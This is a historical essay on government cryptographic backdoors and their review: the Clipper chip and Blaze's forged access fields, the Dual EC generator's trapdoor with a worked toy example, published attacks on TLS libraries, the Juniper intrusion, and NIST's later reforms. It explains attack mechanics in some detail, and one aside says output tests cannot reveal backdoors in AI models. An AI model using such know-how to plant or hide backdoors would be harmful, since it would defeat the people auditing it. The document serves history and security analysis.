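Clipper's cipher, called Skipjack, used an 80-bit key. For each conversation, the two chips used a fresh session key. Before the receiving chip would decrypt anything, it had to receive a valid Law Enforcement Access Field, a 128-bit block that contained a locked copy of the session key. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, sets out its three parts:

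| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit identifier | 32 bits | The serial number of the sender's chip |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | The key to this conversation, locked with a "unit key" unique to the sender's chip |
| Checksum | 16 bits | A short code that lets the receiving chip check that the field is genuine |

The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. An investigator who recorded a call would use the family key to decrypt the block and read the serial number. With legal authorisation, the investigator would send that number to two government agencies, each of which held half of the chip's unit key. Both halves were needed to form the unit key, which decrypted the session key, which in turn decrypted the call.

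The receiving chip could test only the checksum. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the 80 bits in the middle were the session key.

### The five reviewers

Nobody outside the government could examine Skipjack, and many cryptographers suspected it had a backdoor. Clinton had promised that respected outside experts would see the confidential details and publicly report their findings. NIST invited eleven people, six of whom declined. Reviewers would need a security clearance and could not reveal how the cipher worked.

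The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They knew the field well, and some also knew the NSA well. Tuchman had led the IBM team that worked with the NSA on DES, and Kent already knew some of the agency's ciphers for classified data. Maher had the clearest conflict of interest because he was helping to build AT&T's Clipper phone before and during the review.

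The reviewers first met on June 21, 1993, and published their findings on July 28 in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They held two three-day meetings at a supercomputing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses and worked separately in between, as their other commitments allowed. Skipjack's designer took them through the complete algorithm, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The head of the NSA team that had tried to break the algorithm described the team's methods and results. NSA staff also briefed them on the access field, key generation and the chip's defences against being taken apart, and the reviewers found everyone forthcoming.

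A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so the reviewers concentrated on the NSA's process. They learned that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year, and that it belonged to a family of ciphers the agency trusted with classified data. Brickell specified tests of whether the cipher's output looked random, and Denning ran these and others on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA, where agency staff helped write the programs. She took suggestions from Martin Hellman, who had criticized DES, and checked Skipjack against differential cryptanalysis. The tests revealed no weakness, but passing them is fairly weak evidence of security, since a cipher can produce random-looking output and still have a hidden flaw. The reviewers relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own attempts to support the claim that nobody could find a shortcut.

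The reviewers reached three conclusions, including that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack on Skipjack and that its strength did not depend on secrecy, although the government had to keep it secret for other reasons.

The third concerned brute force. A Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, searching Skipjack's keys becomes as cheap as searching DES keys was in 1993 after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years. The reviewers concluded that brute force posed no significant risk for 30 to 40 years. The arithmetic is right, but the benchmark was weaker than they implied. They relied on the fact that nobody had shown they could break DES, and weeks later the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented his design for a $1 million machine to do it.

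The report covered only the cipher. Brickell and colleagues wrote that the security of a conversation depended on the whole system, including the access field and the agencies holding the keys. Parts of that system were still being designed, so they left the full system for a final report.

### Blaze's forged access fields

Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when a group from the NSA came to explain key escrow. He and a colleague asked, half joking, whether they could post their notes on the internet, and the visitors agreed enthusiastically. A week after the notes appeared, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters, and he came home with prototypes of a plug-in computer card, code-named Tessera, that would encrypt email and files using a relative of the Clipper chip. The NSA asked him only to experiment with the cards and perhaps find interesting uses for them.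 He asked whether he could publish his results, and the agency agreed.

Blaze tested what stopped someone from using Skipjack without sending a working access field. He did not try to break the cipher or open the chip, but sent the card altered fields to see which it would accept. The card rejected both a field with a single bit changed and a genuine field from an earlier session, relying entirely on the checksum.

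A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. If a cheat sends the chip 128 random bits, the chip decrypts them with the family key and gets more random bits, which have a 1 in 65,536 chance of containing the right checksum. The sender can use their own card to test one random field after another, and will need 65,536 tries on average. Each took Blaze's card about 38 milliseconds:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

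That is an average, and about three in four searches would finish within an hour. Splitting the work among 60 cards would cut the time to under 45 seconds. The recipient's unmodified chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally. An investigator who opened the field would find a valid checksum but a meaningless serial number and key.

If both users wanted to cheat, they did not need to search. The sender could leave the field out, and the recipient could generate a valid one with their own card and feed it back into that card.

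Blaze acknowledged the method's limits. The search took too long for live phone calls, Clipper's first use, though he made it work in a program for storing encrypted files. The method harmed investigators but did not expose users' messages.

He sent a draft to his contacts at the NSA, who were "extremely good natured about it", and he thanked the agency for its openness in the published paper. Some AT&T executives were less pleased that an employee had found a flaw in technology the company was selling, but Bell Laboratories managers defended his right to publish. In June 1994 *The New York Times* ran the story at the top of its front page.

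Ferguson (1994), in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, forwarded NIST's response to a mailing list of cryptographers. NIST accepted the arithmetic but did not accept that this was a flaw. It argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap could more easily use a different encryption product, and that the delay protected phone calls. NIST also explained why the checksum was so short. Equipment makers had opposed a checksum because they worried that transmission errors would make the devices hard to use, and they had accepted it only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took up 80 bits. An early design had allowed 25 bits for the serial number, but this was too few for several manufacturers to share, so the designers raised it to 32, which left 16 for the checksum.

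With a 23-bit checksum, the same search on one card would have taken almost four days on average. Blaze suggested making room for a 32-bit checksum by including only 64 bits of the encrypted session key and letting investigators find the other 16 by trial and error. The search would then have taken about five years. According to NIST, the NSA had already added protections to the production version of the card.

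NIST also stated that the chip's designers had "fully understood" such attacks from the start. No outsider could check this, and NIST had an incentive to say it after the front-page story, but it is easy to believe because the calculation takes one line. If it is true, the government promoted Clipper as a way to preserve wiretaps while knowing that users with some patience could prevent them.

Clipper failed commercially. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but he also thinks key escrow would have failed anyway. It required an expensive chip to do what software could increasingly do at almost no cost, and a central store of everyone's keys was an obvious target for thieves. By the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules.

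### Outsiders examine Skipjack

On June 24, 1998, the government declassified Skipjack, and NIST put the description on its website. Cryptographers could now test the panel's main conclusion. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) say in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* that they wrote up their first observations after several hours of analysis.

The best attack used a new form of differential cryptanalysis, which Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) describe in full in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*. The new method uses impossible changes in the difference between two messages, whereas the usual method uses likely ones.

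Skipjack splits each 64-bit block into four 16-bit words and scrambles them in 32 rounds. If two blocks differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words must be the same after round 16. If two blocks differ only in the first word after round 28, working backwards shows that their fourth words must have been different after round 16. These requirements contradict each other, so no key can turn the first pattern of differences into the second.

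An attacker can use this to eliminate keys. For each suitable pair of messages, the attacker crosses off the keys that would mean the impossible change had taken place. Against a version of Skipjack with 31 rounds, each pair rules out about 2³² keys. After 2⁴⁹ pairs, roughly one key in eight is left, and the attacker tries those one by one. The total work equals about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, which is only four times faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys, and the attack needs more than two million terabytes of memory.

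The attack is useless against the full 32 rounds. Each pair rules out only about 2¹⁶ keys, but analysing the pair takes at least as much work as 2²⁷ encryptions. Eliminating one key therefore takes at least the work of about 2,000 encryptions, while trying that key takes one.

One round is a thin margin, and small changes could make the cipher easy to break. When the researchers removed three of its 320 XOR operations (a simple way of combining bits), they could break the result on a personal computer in seconds. Nobody uses that weakened version, though, and in 2005 Biham and colleagues still listed no shortcut that worked on the full cipher, twelve years after the panel had said there was no significant risk of one.

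### What the panel could not settle

The reviewers were right about Skipjack's strength, but for five years nobody else could confirm it. Their report described their work and their conclusion but left out the algorithm's design, so other cryptographers could not check it for mistakes. Readers could judge the report only by who the five reviewers were, how long they had spent and how much they had relied on the NSA. The Office of Technology Assessment found that some people in industry and among the public hesitated to accept a federal endorsement in place of wide inspection. Their hesitation was reasonable in 1993, even though the endorsement turned out to be correct.

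A review like this can still be useful. Five competent people with their reputations at stake saw the whole design, and they would probably have caught a crude backdoor. They might have missed a subtle one, because they had only five weeks and ran their tests with the NSA's help.

The government's narrow question to the panel did more damage than the secrecy around the answer. It asked whether the cipher was strong, which mattered to buyers. The panel's published findings did not cover whether the access field would work, which was the concern of the police and Congress. Readers could easily have taken "no significant risk" as a verdict on Clipper as a whole. The NSA had briefed the reviewers on the access field, and according to NIST the field's designers already knew the checksum's limits, but the panel's report does not discuss the checksum. Scope is likely to matter just as much in the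 2026 proposals for outside assessors of AI models.

The panel did make one claim about the wider system, which was that keeping Skipjack secret would protect the NSA's design techniques and stop people from building devices that used the cipher without a working access field. Blaze managed to use the cipher without a working access field, with a government-supplied card and no knowledge of the cipher's design, so the second reason was much weaker than it looked.

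The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that more open inspection before the standard was adopted would have let the government deal with such problems earlier. Some of that inspection was already happening. On January 27, 1994, the month before the government adopted the standard, Ken Shirriff pointed out in an internet discussion group that people might be able to forge the access field by brute force. Blaze acknowledges this in a footnote.

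## A random number standard that could hold a secret key, 2004 to 2015

In 2006 NIST published a standard that may have given the NSA a key without users' knowledge, whereas Clipper's users had known that the government would hold one. The standard set out four methods of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, two of which the NSA had supplied. One of those two was Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC), which uses two fixed public constants. Because the NSA chose the constants, it could have kept a secret number that would let it predict the generator's output.

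Anyone with the right training can check that such a number exists, and researchers have shown how to use one to attack real software. The claim that the NSA kept the number depends on documents and press reports.

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A good cipher does not protect a message if an eavesdropper can guess the key. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that a computer collects a little physical randomness from its unpredictable parts, and a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps a secret number, called its internal state, which it updates as it runs. Anyone who learns the state can repeat the generator's calculations and get every later output.

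When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, each side sends the other some random numbers unencrypted, so that no two connections are the same. The website's server may use the same generator for its random numbers and for the connection's secret key. An eavesdropper can therefore see some of the generator's outputs, and the generator is safe only if those outputs don't help predict the others.

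### How the trapdoor works

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Cryptographers do this arithmetic modulo a prime number p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. A fixed rule, called addition, combines any two points on the curve into another point on it. Adding together s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. Computers can calculate sQ quickly even when s is enormous, but throughout this period nobody had published a practical way to find s from Q and sQ on a large curve.

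Dual EC's two constants are points called P and Q. When the internal state is s, the generator does two things:

- It outputs the x-coordinate of sQ.
- It takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

Suppose that someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. Then

e × (sQ) = s × (eQ) = sP

This person reads the x-coordinate of sQ from the output and uses the curve's equation to find the y-coordinate. They can then multiply the point by e, without knowing s, to get sP, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next state.

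A tiny curve shows this in numbers. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1). This point is on the curve because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and 1² is also 1. Let e = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6). On this curve the multiples of Q repeat every 19 steps, so 48Q is the same point as 10Q. Starting from state 2, the generator runs as follows:

| State s | sQ | Output | sP | Next state |
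|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (6, 3) | 6 | 6Q = (16, 13) | 16 |
| 16 | (10, 11) | 10 | 48Q = 10Q = (7, 11) | 7 |
| 7 | (0, 6) | 0 | 21Q = 2Q = (6, 3) | 6 |

An observer who knows e sees only the first output, 6. Putting x = 6 into the equation gives y² = 230, or 9 modulo 17, so y is 3 or 14. Three times the point (6, 3) is (16, 13), and three times (6, 14) is (16, 4). Both results have x-coordinate 16, so the next state is 16 whichever y is correct. The observer can then run the generator from state 16 and predict the outputs 10 and 0.

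An observer who doesn't know e could find it on this toy curve by trying all 18 possibilities. The main curve in the standard has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, far too many to try.

The real Dual EC generator also drops the first 16 bits of the 256-bit x-coordinate and releases the other 240, or 30 bytes. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, Shumow and Ferguson showed that an attacker can get around this by trying all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values for the missing bits. Only about half of them give a point on the curve, which leaves about 2¹⁵, or 32,768, candidates for the next state. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the next output and compares it with the generator's actual output.

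In Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, two more bytes of output were always enough to identify the right state. That was slightly lucky. A wrong candidate has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching two bytes, but there are so many candidates that about two searches in five should leave at least one wrong one. A few more bytes rule out any wrong candidates that remain, and an ordinary computer can do the whole search in seconds.

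### Why testing the output would not reveal the trapdoor

No test of the generator could show whether anyone held e, even one that searched billions of outputs for patterns. The curve has a prime number of points, so whatever Q a designer picks, some e satisfies P = eQ. An honest designer picks Q at random and never learns e, while a dishonest one picks e at random and calculates Q from it. In both cases Q is equally likely to be any usable point on the curve, so the outputs follow exactly the same probabilities. The randomness tests that the Clipper reviewers ran on Skipjack had a similar limit, and so do tests for backdoors in AI models.

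Government certification was no better at detecting the trapdoor. A testing laboratory gave the product set inputs and checked that its outputs matched answers computed with the NSA's P and Q, so a product using those suspicious constants could pass. The rules barred certification if the maker had replaced them with safer ones.

In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual EC's output bits were slightly biased, and in May two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his result. Gjøsteen called the practical impact modest, but John Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors at NIST, later acknowledged that the bias violated NIST's requirements (Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*). A strict tester could have rejected the generator for this without suspecting a trapdoor, because the bias exists whether or not anyone knows e.

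NIST published the standard in June 2006 without changing the number of bits dropped from each x-coordinate. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping about half of each x-coordinate to remedy the bias. This would also have closed the trapdoor, because an attacker would have had around 2¹²⁸ values to try.

A useful audit would have covered how the NSA made Q. A well-known and reassuring method was to publish an arbitrary string of text, put it through a hash function (a public procedure that turns any input into an unpredictable number), and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone could repeat the calculation, and a designer who made Q this way could not have started from a chosen e.

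### How Dual EC became a standard

The project began around 1998 in an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee that wrote standards for banks. It made little progress until about 2003, and by then staff of NIST and the NSA were doing most of the work. ANSI charged for its documents and few academics took part, so the cryptographers most likely to find a flaw rarely saw the drafts.

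The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting its own standard for random numbers, which did not include Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the NSA's constants. ISO adopted a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

NSA employees attended NIST's public workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. It was obviously very slow. Johnson argued that it offered "increased assurance" in return because its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem, but this was true only if nobody knew e.

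NIST was poorly placed to question this. In an internal draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from Johnson or "one of the NSA guys". The published standard named only NIST authors. Bernstein and colleagues found no document from the time that identified the NSA as the generator's source, although outside critics were calling it the NSA's work by late 2007.

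### Questions about P and Q

On October 27, 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was, in essence, "the public key for some random private key". The private key is the secret number that opens the trapdoor described above. Johnson added that Q could have been generated by a standard public method, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he had missed the significance of this at the time.

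Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom found the trapdoor independently and described it in a patent application in January 2005. They proposed ways to prevent the trapdoor and ways to use it to give law enforcement access to messages. The US Patent Office sent the application to the Defense Department, which could have asked for a secrecy order like the one George Davida received in 1978. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the trapdoor by April 2005.

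The department recommended against secrecy. The reviewers may have seen nothing worth protecting, or they may not have wanted to draw attention to the application. It went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard, but cryptographers generally didn't notice it until December 2013. Brown said he had filed it partly to put the risk on the public record "quietly".

Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the problem to the ANSI committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. In his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalled that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat" and wrote that the obvious solution would have been to replace the constants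 with verifiably random ones.

NIST instead added an appendix on how users could make their own constants. It still recommended the published ones and required certified products to use them. Its staff had looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but as Kostyuk and Landau point out, they should have asked whether it was possible for someone to corrupt it.

NIST revised the standard in March 2007. In the first version, software could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state between requests, and this often defeated the trapdoor. After the generator used state s, someone with e could work out sP, but the extra data changed s before the generator multiplied it by P. The revision made the generator calculate sP at the end of each request and mix in the extra data afterwards. The attacker could again recover the state and then only had to guess the extra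 data.

The official reason for the change was to stop someone who stole the current state from working out the previous output. Bernstein and colleagues say a simpler change would have done this without helping an attacker who held the trapdoor. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014), written by critics of the NSA, suggests that the agency realised the extra data had broken its trapdoor and persuaded NIST to repair it. The paper calls this a theory, and the stated purpose was a real security goal.

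### The public warning in 2007

Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk on the trapdoor in August 2007 at Crypto, a leading cryptography conference. They wrote in capital letters on their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting it. They did not know how Q was chosen, so they could not say whether the designer knew e.

That November, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier took the warning to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, published on Schneier on Security, and advised against using Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it would not withdraw the algorithm and had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers. For the reasons above, NIST could not have found such evidence by examining the generator.

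Dual EC stayed in use after this, although most academic cryptographers thought it was finished. Dozens of commercial software libraries had certified versions of it. It was also the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security sold to software developers. Few people outside the industry knew this until 2013.

### The Snowden documents and the RSA contract

In September 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on secret NSA documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme costing $250 million a year that worked with technology companies, openly or covertly, to make their products easier to spy on. One listed aim was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

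The *Times* described a 2006 NIST standard with a "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007. It did not name the standard, but this was almost certainly Dual EC. According to the newspaper, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, written the standard and pushed it on ISO, an effort the agency called "a challenge in finesse".

NIST reopened the standard for comment within five days and soon advised people to stop using Dual EC. On September 19, 2013, RSA told developers to stop using its default generator, as Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted that day. NIST removed Dual EC from its approved list in 2015. By then it was also reforming how it wrote standards.

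In December 2013, Menn (2013) reported in the Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA, which might explain why the company chose such a slow generator. Two sources familiar with the contract told him that it made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division earned in the previous year, according to a passage of the report quoted by the blogger Gruber (2013).

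RSA said that press coverage had accused it of entering a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into its products, and it "categorically" denied this. A blog at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, examined the statement closely. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) quotes another part, in which RSA denied ever making a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products".

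In both sentences, RSA addresses what it knew and intended, without denying that the NSA paid it or that the payment was connected to the default. RSA may well have taken money to promote a generator it believed was sound, which would fit both the Reuters report and the denial.

RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in February 2014 that the company's encryption customers were increasingly the federal government and its suppliers, and that having Dual EC as the default helped RSA meet certification requirements. Certification can't be the whole explanation. According to Heninger in *Special Request*, a history of cryptographic backdoors, RSA made Dual EC its default in 2004, two years before NIST published the standard. The standard also offered three faster generators.

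### Did the NSA keep the key?

Nobody has published e for the NSA's constants or shown that the agency used it to read a message. Heninger wrote in 2021 that there was still no way to prove that the standard had a backdoor. The evidence varies in strength:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Whoever made P and Q could have kept e and predicted the output | Mathematics that anyone can check, and working attacks |
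| The NSA supplied P and Q | Statements by NIST's Kelsey |
| The NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to make Q | Johnson's email of October 2004 |
| The NSA built in the weakness deliberately | The *Times* report on classified memos, and the circumstances |
| The NSA paid RSA to make Dual EC the default | Two unnamed sources in the Reuters report |
| The NSA has e | Inference from the claims above |

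The NSA's account comes mainly from Richard George, who was technical director of its protective half until 2011. In a May 2014 talk, he said the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard so that it could use the generator itself. He had expected nobody else to choose it, because it was ugly and slow, and said others were free to use their own constants. He also said he had challenged critics to make their own constants and recover the secret information in real life, and that nobody had done it.

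George's account is plausible for the NSA's own devices, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. An agency that expected no other users had little reason to promote the generator internationally, and even less to pay a company to make it the default. George did not explain why other constants were barred from certification or why Johnson had to keep quiet about a safer Q. A deliberate trapdoor is a much better explanation, though part of the case for it depends on documents and sources that outsiders cannot fully examine.

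Although the NSA could prove that it has e by publishing it, it could never prove that it doesn't, since nobody can verify that an agency has destroyed every copy of a number. It could have avoided this problem in 2004 by generating Q from a public string, which would have taken almost no effort.

### Attacks on real software

Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) had answered George's challenge a month before he described it. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, they attacked software that uses TLS, the system that protects web connections. They tested the C and Java versions of RSA's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, which is part of Windows, and OpenSSL, a widely used free library.

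The researchers did not know e, the secret number relating the NSA's constants, so they chose their own secret number, made a new Q from it, and put that Q into each library. For BSAFE and SChannel, they had to reverse-engineer the compiled programs to find the constants and get past the tampering checks. They then recorded encrypted connections and attacked the recordings using only what an eavesdropper would see.

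The attacks worked, but the amount of computation they took depended on details that seem unrelated to security. The table gives the longest time each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors, and how many ordinary server processors would be enough to break a connection in one second on average.

| Library | What the eavesdropper has | Longest time on the cluster | Processors for a one-second attack |
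|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 60 consecutive bytes of output | 2 seconds | 16 |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 bytes | 64 minutes | 38,500 |
| SChannel, using earlier connections | 28 bytes | 63 minutes | 37,100 |
| SChannel, using one connection | 32 bytes, partly altered | 183 minutes | 106,000 |
| OpenSSL after a repair, extra data mostly known | 32 bytes | 1 second | 3 |
| OpenSSL after a repair, extra data less well known | 32 bytes | 83 minutes | 44,200 |

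A few bytes of output make a large difference to the work needed to attack the two versions of BSAFE. The C version reveals a full 30-byte block, so only the 16 dropped bits are missing and the attacker has about one million candidates to try (30 × 2¹⁵, because the block can start in any of 30 places). The Java version reveals only 28 bytes, which leaves 32 bits missing and about two billion candidates. Even so, Checkoway and colleagues estimated that most of the attacks would use between $0.00001 and $1 of electricity per connection.

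OpenSSL mixed in the time, a counter and the process ID before each request, so an attacker had to guess these too. Each unknown bit of the counter doubled the work. OpenSSL also had a bug that shut Dual EC down as soon as it was switched on, and the researchers had to fix it before they could attack the generator. The library had passed government certification with this bug, so the laboratory's tests had missed both a possible trapdoor and the generator's failure to run.

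The number of people exposed is much less certain. Of the 21.8 million web servers that responded to the researchers' scan, only 720 carried the identifying mark of BSAFE for Java. The C version carries no such mark by default, so the researchers could not count the servers using it. SChannel was far more common, but Windows used Dual EC only if someone selected it.

An NSA employee had also co-written a proposal called Extended Random, which the Defense Department requested and funded. It would have made TLS reveal more random bytes, reducing the work needed to attack BSAFE for Java by a factor of about 65,000. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) found no security benefit and offered two explanations: the NSA wrongly believed the proposal improved security, or the agency wanted to make attacks easier. The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal. The copy of BSAFE for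 Java that Checkoway and colleagues studied contained code for it, which RSA had switched off.

### Intruders replace Juniper's constant

Companies and the US government used Juniper Networks' NetScreen devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between offices or between staff and their employer. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of old versions of ScreenOS and worked out what had happened (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018).

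Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008 with two precautions. It used its own Q in place of the NSA's, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have hidden the numbers that an attacker needs. The second precaution never worked. The second generator was supposed to run in a loop until a counter passed 31, but an earlier step had already set that counter to 32, so the loop never started. That step also left Dual EC's raw output in the memory where the rest of the program read its random numbers.

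In the same release, the random number that the device sends unencrypted at the start of a connection grew from 20 bytes to 32. The attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, so it would have been impractical at the old length. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from the extra length. They could not tell whether Juniper's engineers had made these changes by accident. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS did not notice that the second generator never ran.

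In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. They had to change little more than that constant and the expected answer in a self-test. They presumably knew the secret number for the new Q, which would have let them read traffic from devices that customers had updated with Juniper's official software. The new output was indistinguishable from the old, and the change went unnoticed for more than three years. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack was practical by buying a NetScreen device, installing their own Q and decrypting VPN connections to it.

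The case undermines the usual defence of such trapdoors, which is that only the agency can exploit them. The NSA calls such a weakness NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Dual EC looks like an ideal example, since it is secure against everyone who lacks the secret number e. But the intruders at Juniper got around this by changing whose secret number would open the existing trapdoor.

In September 2021 Bloomberg attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The report, which Heninger quotes, cited an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

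In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own constants and did not expose Dual EC's output. Neither claim was true by then, because the devices were shipping with the intruders' Q and the second generator still didn't run. Juniper's first repair in 2015 restored the original Q but kept Dual EC, which the company agreed to remove only after the press covered the researchers' findings. Juniper has never explained how it made the original Q, so nobody outside the company can rule out that someone held the secret number for it from 2008.

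## How the standards body tried to regain trust, 2013 to 2025

In November 2013, two months after newspapers reported that the NSA had weakened one of its cryptographic standards, NIST began reviewing how it made them. In April 2014 it dropped Dual EC, the suspect random number generator, from a draft of the revised standard, which it finalized in 2015. Winning back trust was harder because NIST needed cryptographers around the world to trust its next standard while it still relied on the NSA's expertise and the law required it to consult the agency.

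### The outside review of 2014

NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the institute's outside advisers, to set up a panel of experts. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), names the panel's seven members: Vint Cerf of Google, Edward Felten of Princeton, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium, Ellen Richey of Visa, Ronald Rivest of MIT and Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Rivest had co-invented RSA, and Schrotter was a senior officer of ANSI, which accredits the committee where Dual EC began.

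The panel's job was to examine NIST, not the NSA. Nobody from the NSA came to the panel's one full-day meeting, and NIST could not give the panel its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it. NIST released five large files of documents to the panel on June 10, four days after the date on the reports by Cerf, Felten and Lipner.

Panel members gave different accounts of how much they could check. Cerf wrote that they had completely open access to any document they asked for. Richey wrote that, apart from legal texts, the panel had not reviewed original documents. Preneel called NIST negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it was "complicit in introducing a back door" or whether the NSA had put pressure on its managers. He was right to leave this open, because most of what the panel knew about the episode came from a presentation by NIST staff. The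 other members thought the presentation was candid, and it was unflattering to NIST.

There was less disagreement about NIST's dependence on the NSA. Felten wrote that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment but instead deferred extensively to NSA". According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had only four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC, and Felten noted that none of its staff was an expert on elliptic curves. He also argued that NIST should not have let the NSA choose the constants even if it had known that the agency was honest, because the mere possibility of a trapdoor would put people off the standard.

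The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate, and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Some panel members wanted stronger measures. Rivest wanted all communication between the two agencies about standards to be in writing and on the public record. Preneel would have preferred to end NIST's legal duty to coordinate with the NSA, but Congress has kept that duty.

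Lipner suggested that NIST could take the NSA's secret evaluation of an algorithm into account, but should also publish an unclassified evaluation with consistent results. Readers could then check the published reasoning, though they would have to take NIST's word that the two evaluations agreed.

### New rules and more cryptographers

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Regenscheid, 2016) set out NIST's final rules. Kostyuk and Landau consider two of them critical. NIST would accept submissions to a proposed standard only in writing, which leaves a record of who asked for each change. If the NSA helped develop a standard, NIST would acknowledge the agency as the designer. Had that rule applied in 2006, readers of that year's standard would have known that Dual EC came from the NSA, and more of them might have asked about its constants.

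The rules have gaps. The law lets the NSA keep its employees' names secret. When someone requests documents about joint work under the freedom of information law, both agencies normally review them and may black out parts. Outsiders also have no way to detect unrecorded conversations.

NIST also built up its own expertise. The budget of its computer security division rose from about $9 million in 2004 to $32 million in 2021. By 2019, NIST had more than tripled its number of cryptographers, and it hosted five or six guest researchers in cryptography each year, some sponsored by foreign governments. These cryptographers can challenge the NSA on technical points in a way that the earlier team of four, who were overworked, could not.

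In 2010, before the scandal, NIST and the NSA replaced their 1989 memorandum, which had let the NSA hold up a standard while a dispute went as far as the president. Felten found that the new version dropped this procedure, but a joint working group would still review new techniques before they became public, to ensure they were "consistent with the national security of the United States". In practice, the NSA could still object to a technique before anyone outside government knew about it.

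### A proposal to split the NSA, and a merger instead

Another proposal would have changed the NSA itself. In August 2013 President Obama appointed five people to review US surveillance: the former officials Richard Clarke and Michael Morell, and the law professors Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire. In December they recommended making the NSA's protective half, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. They also urged the government to support encryption standards and not undermine them.

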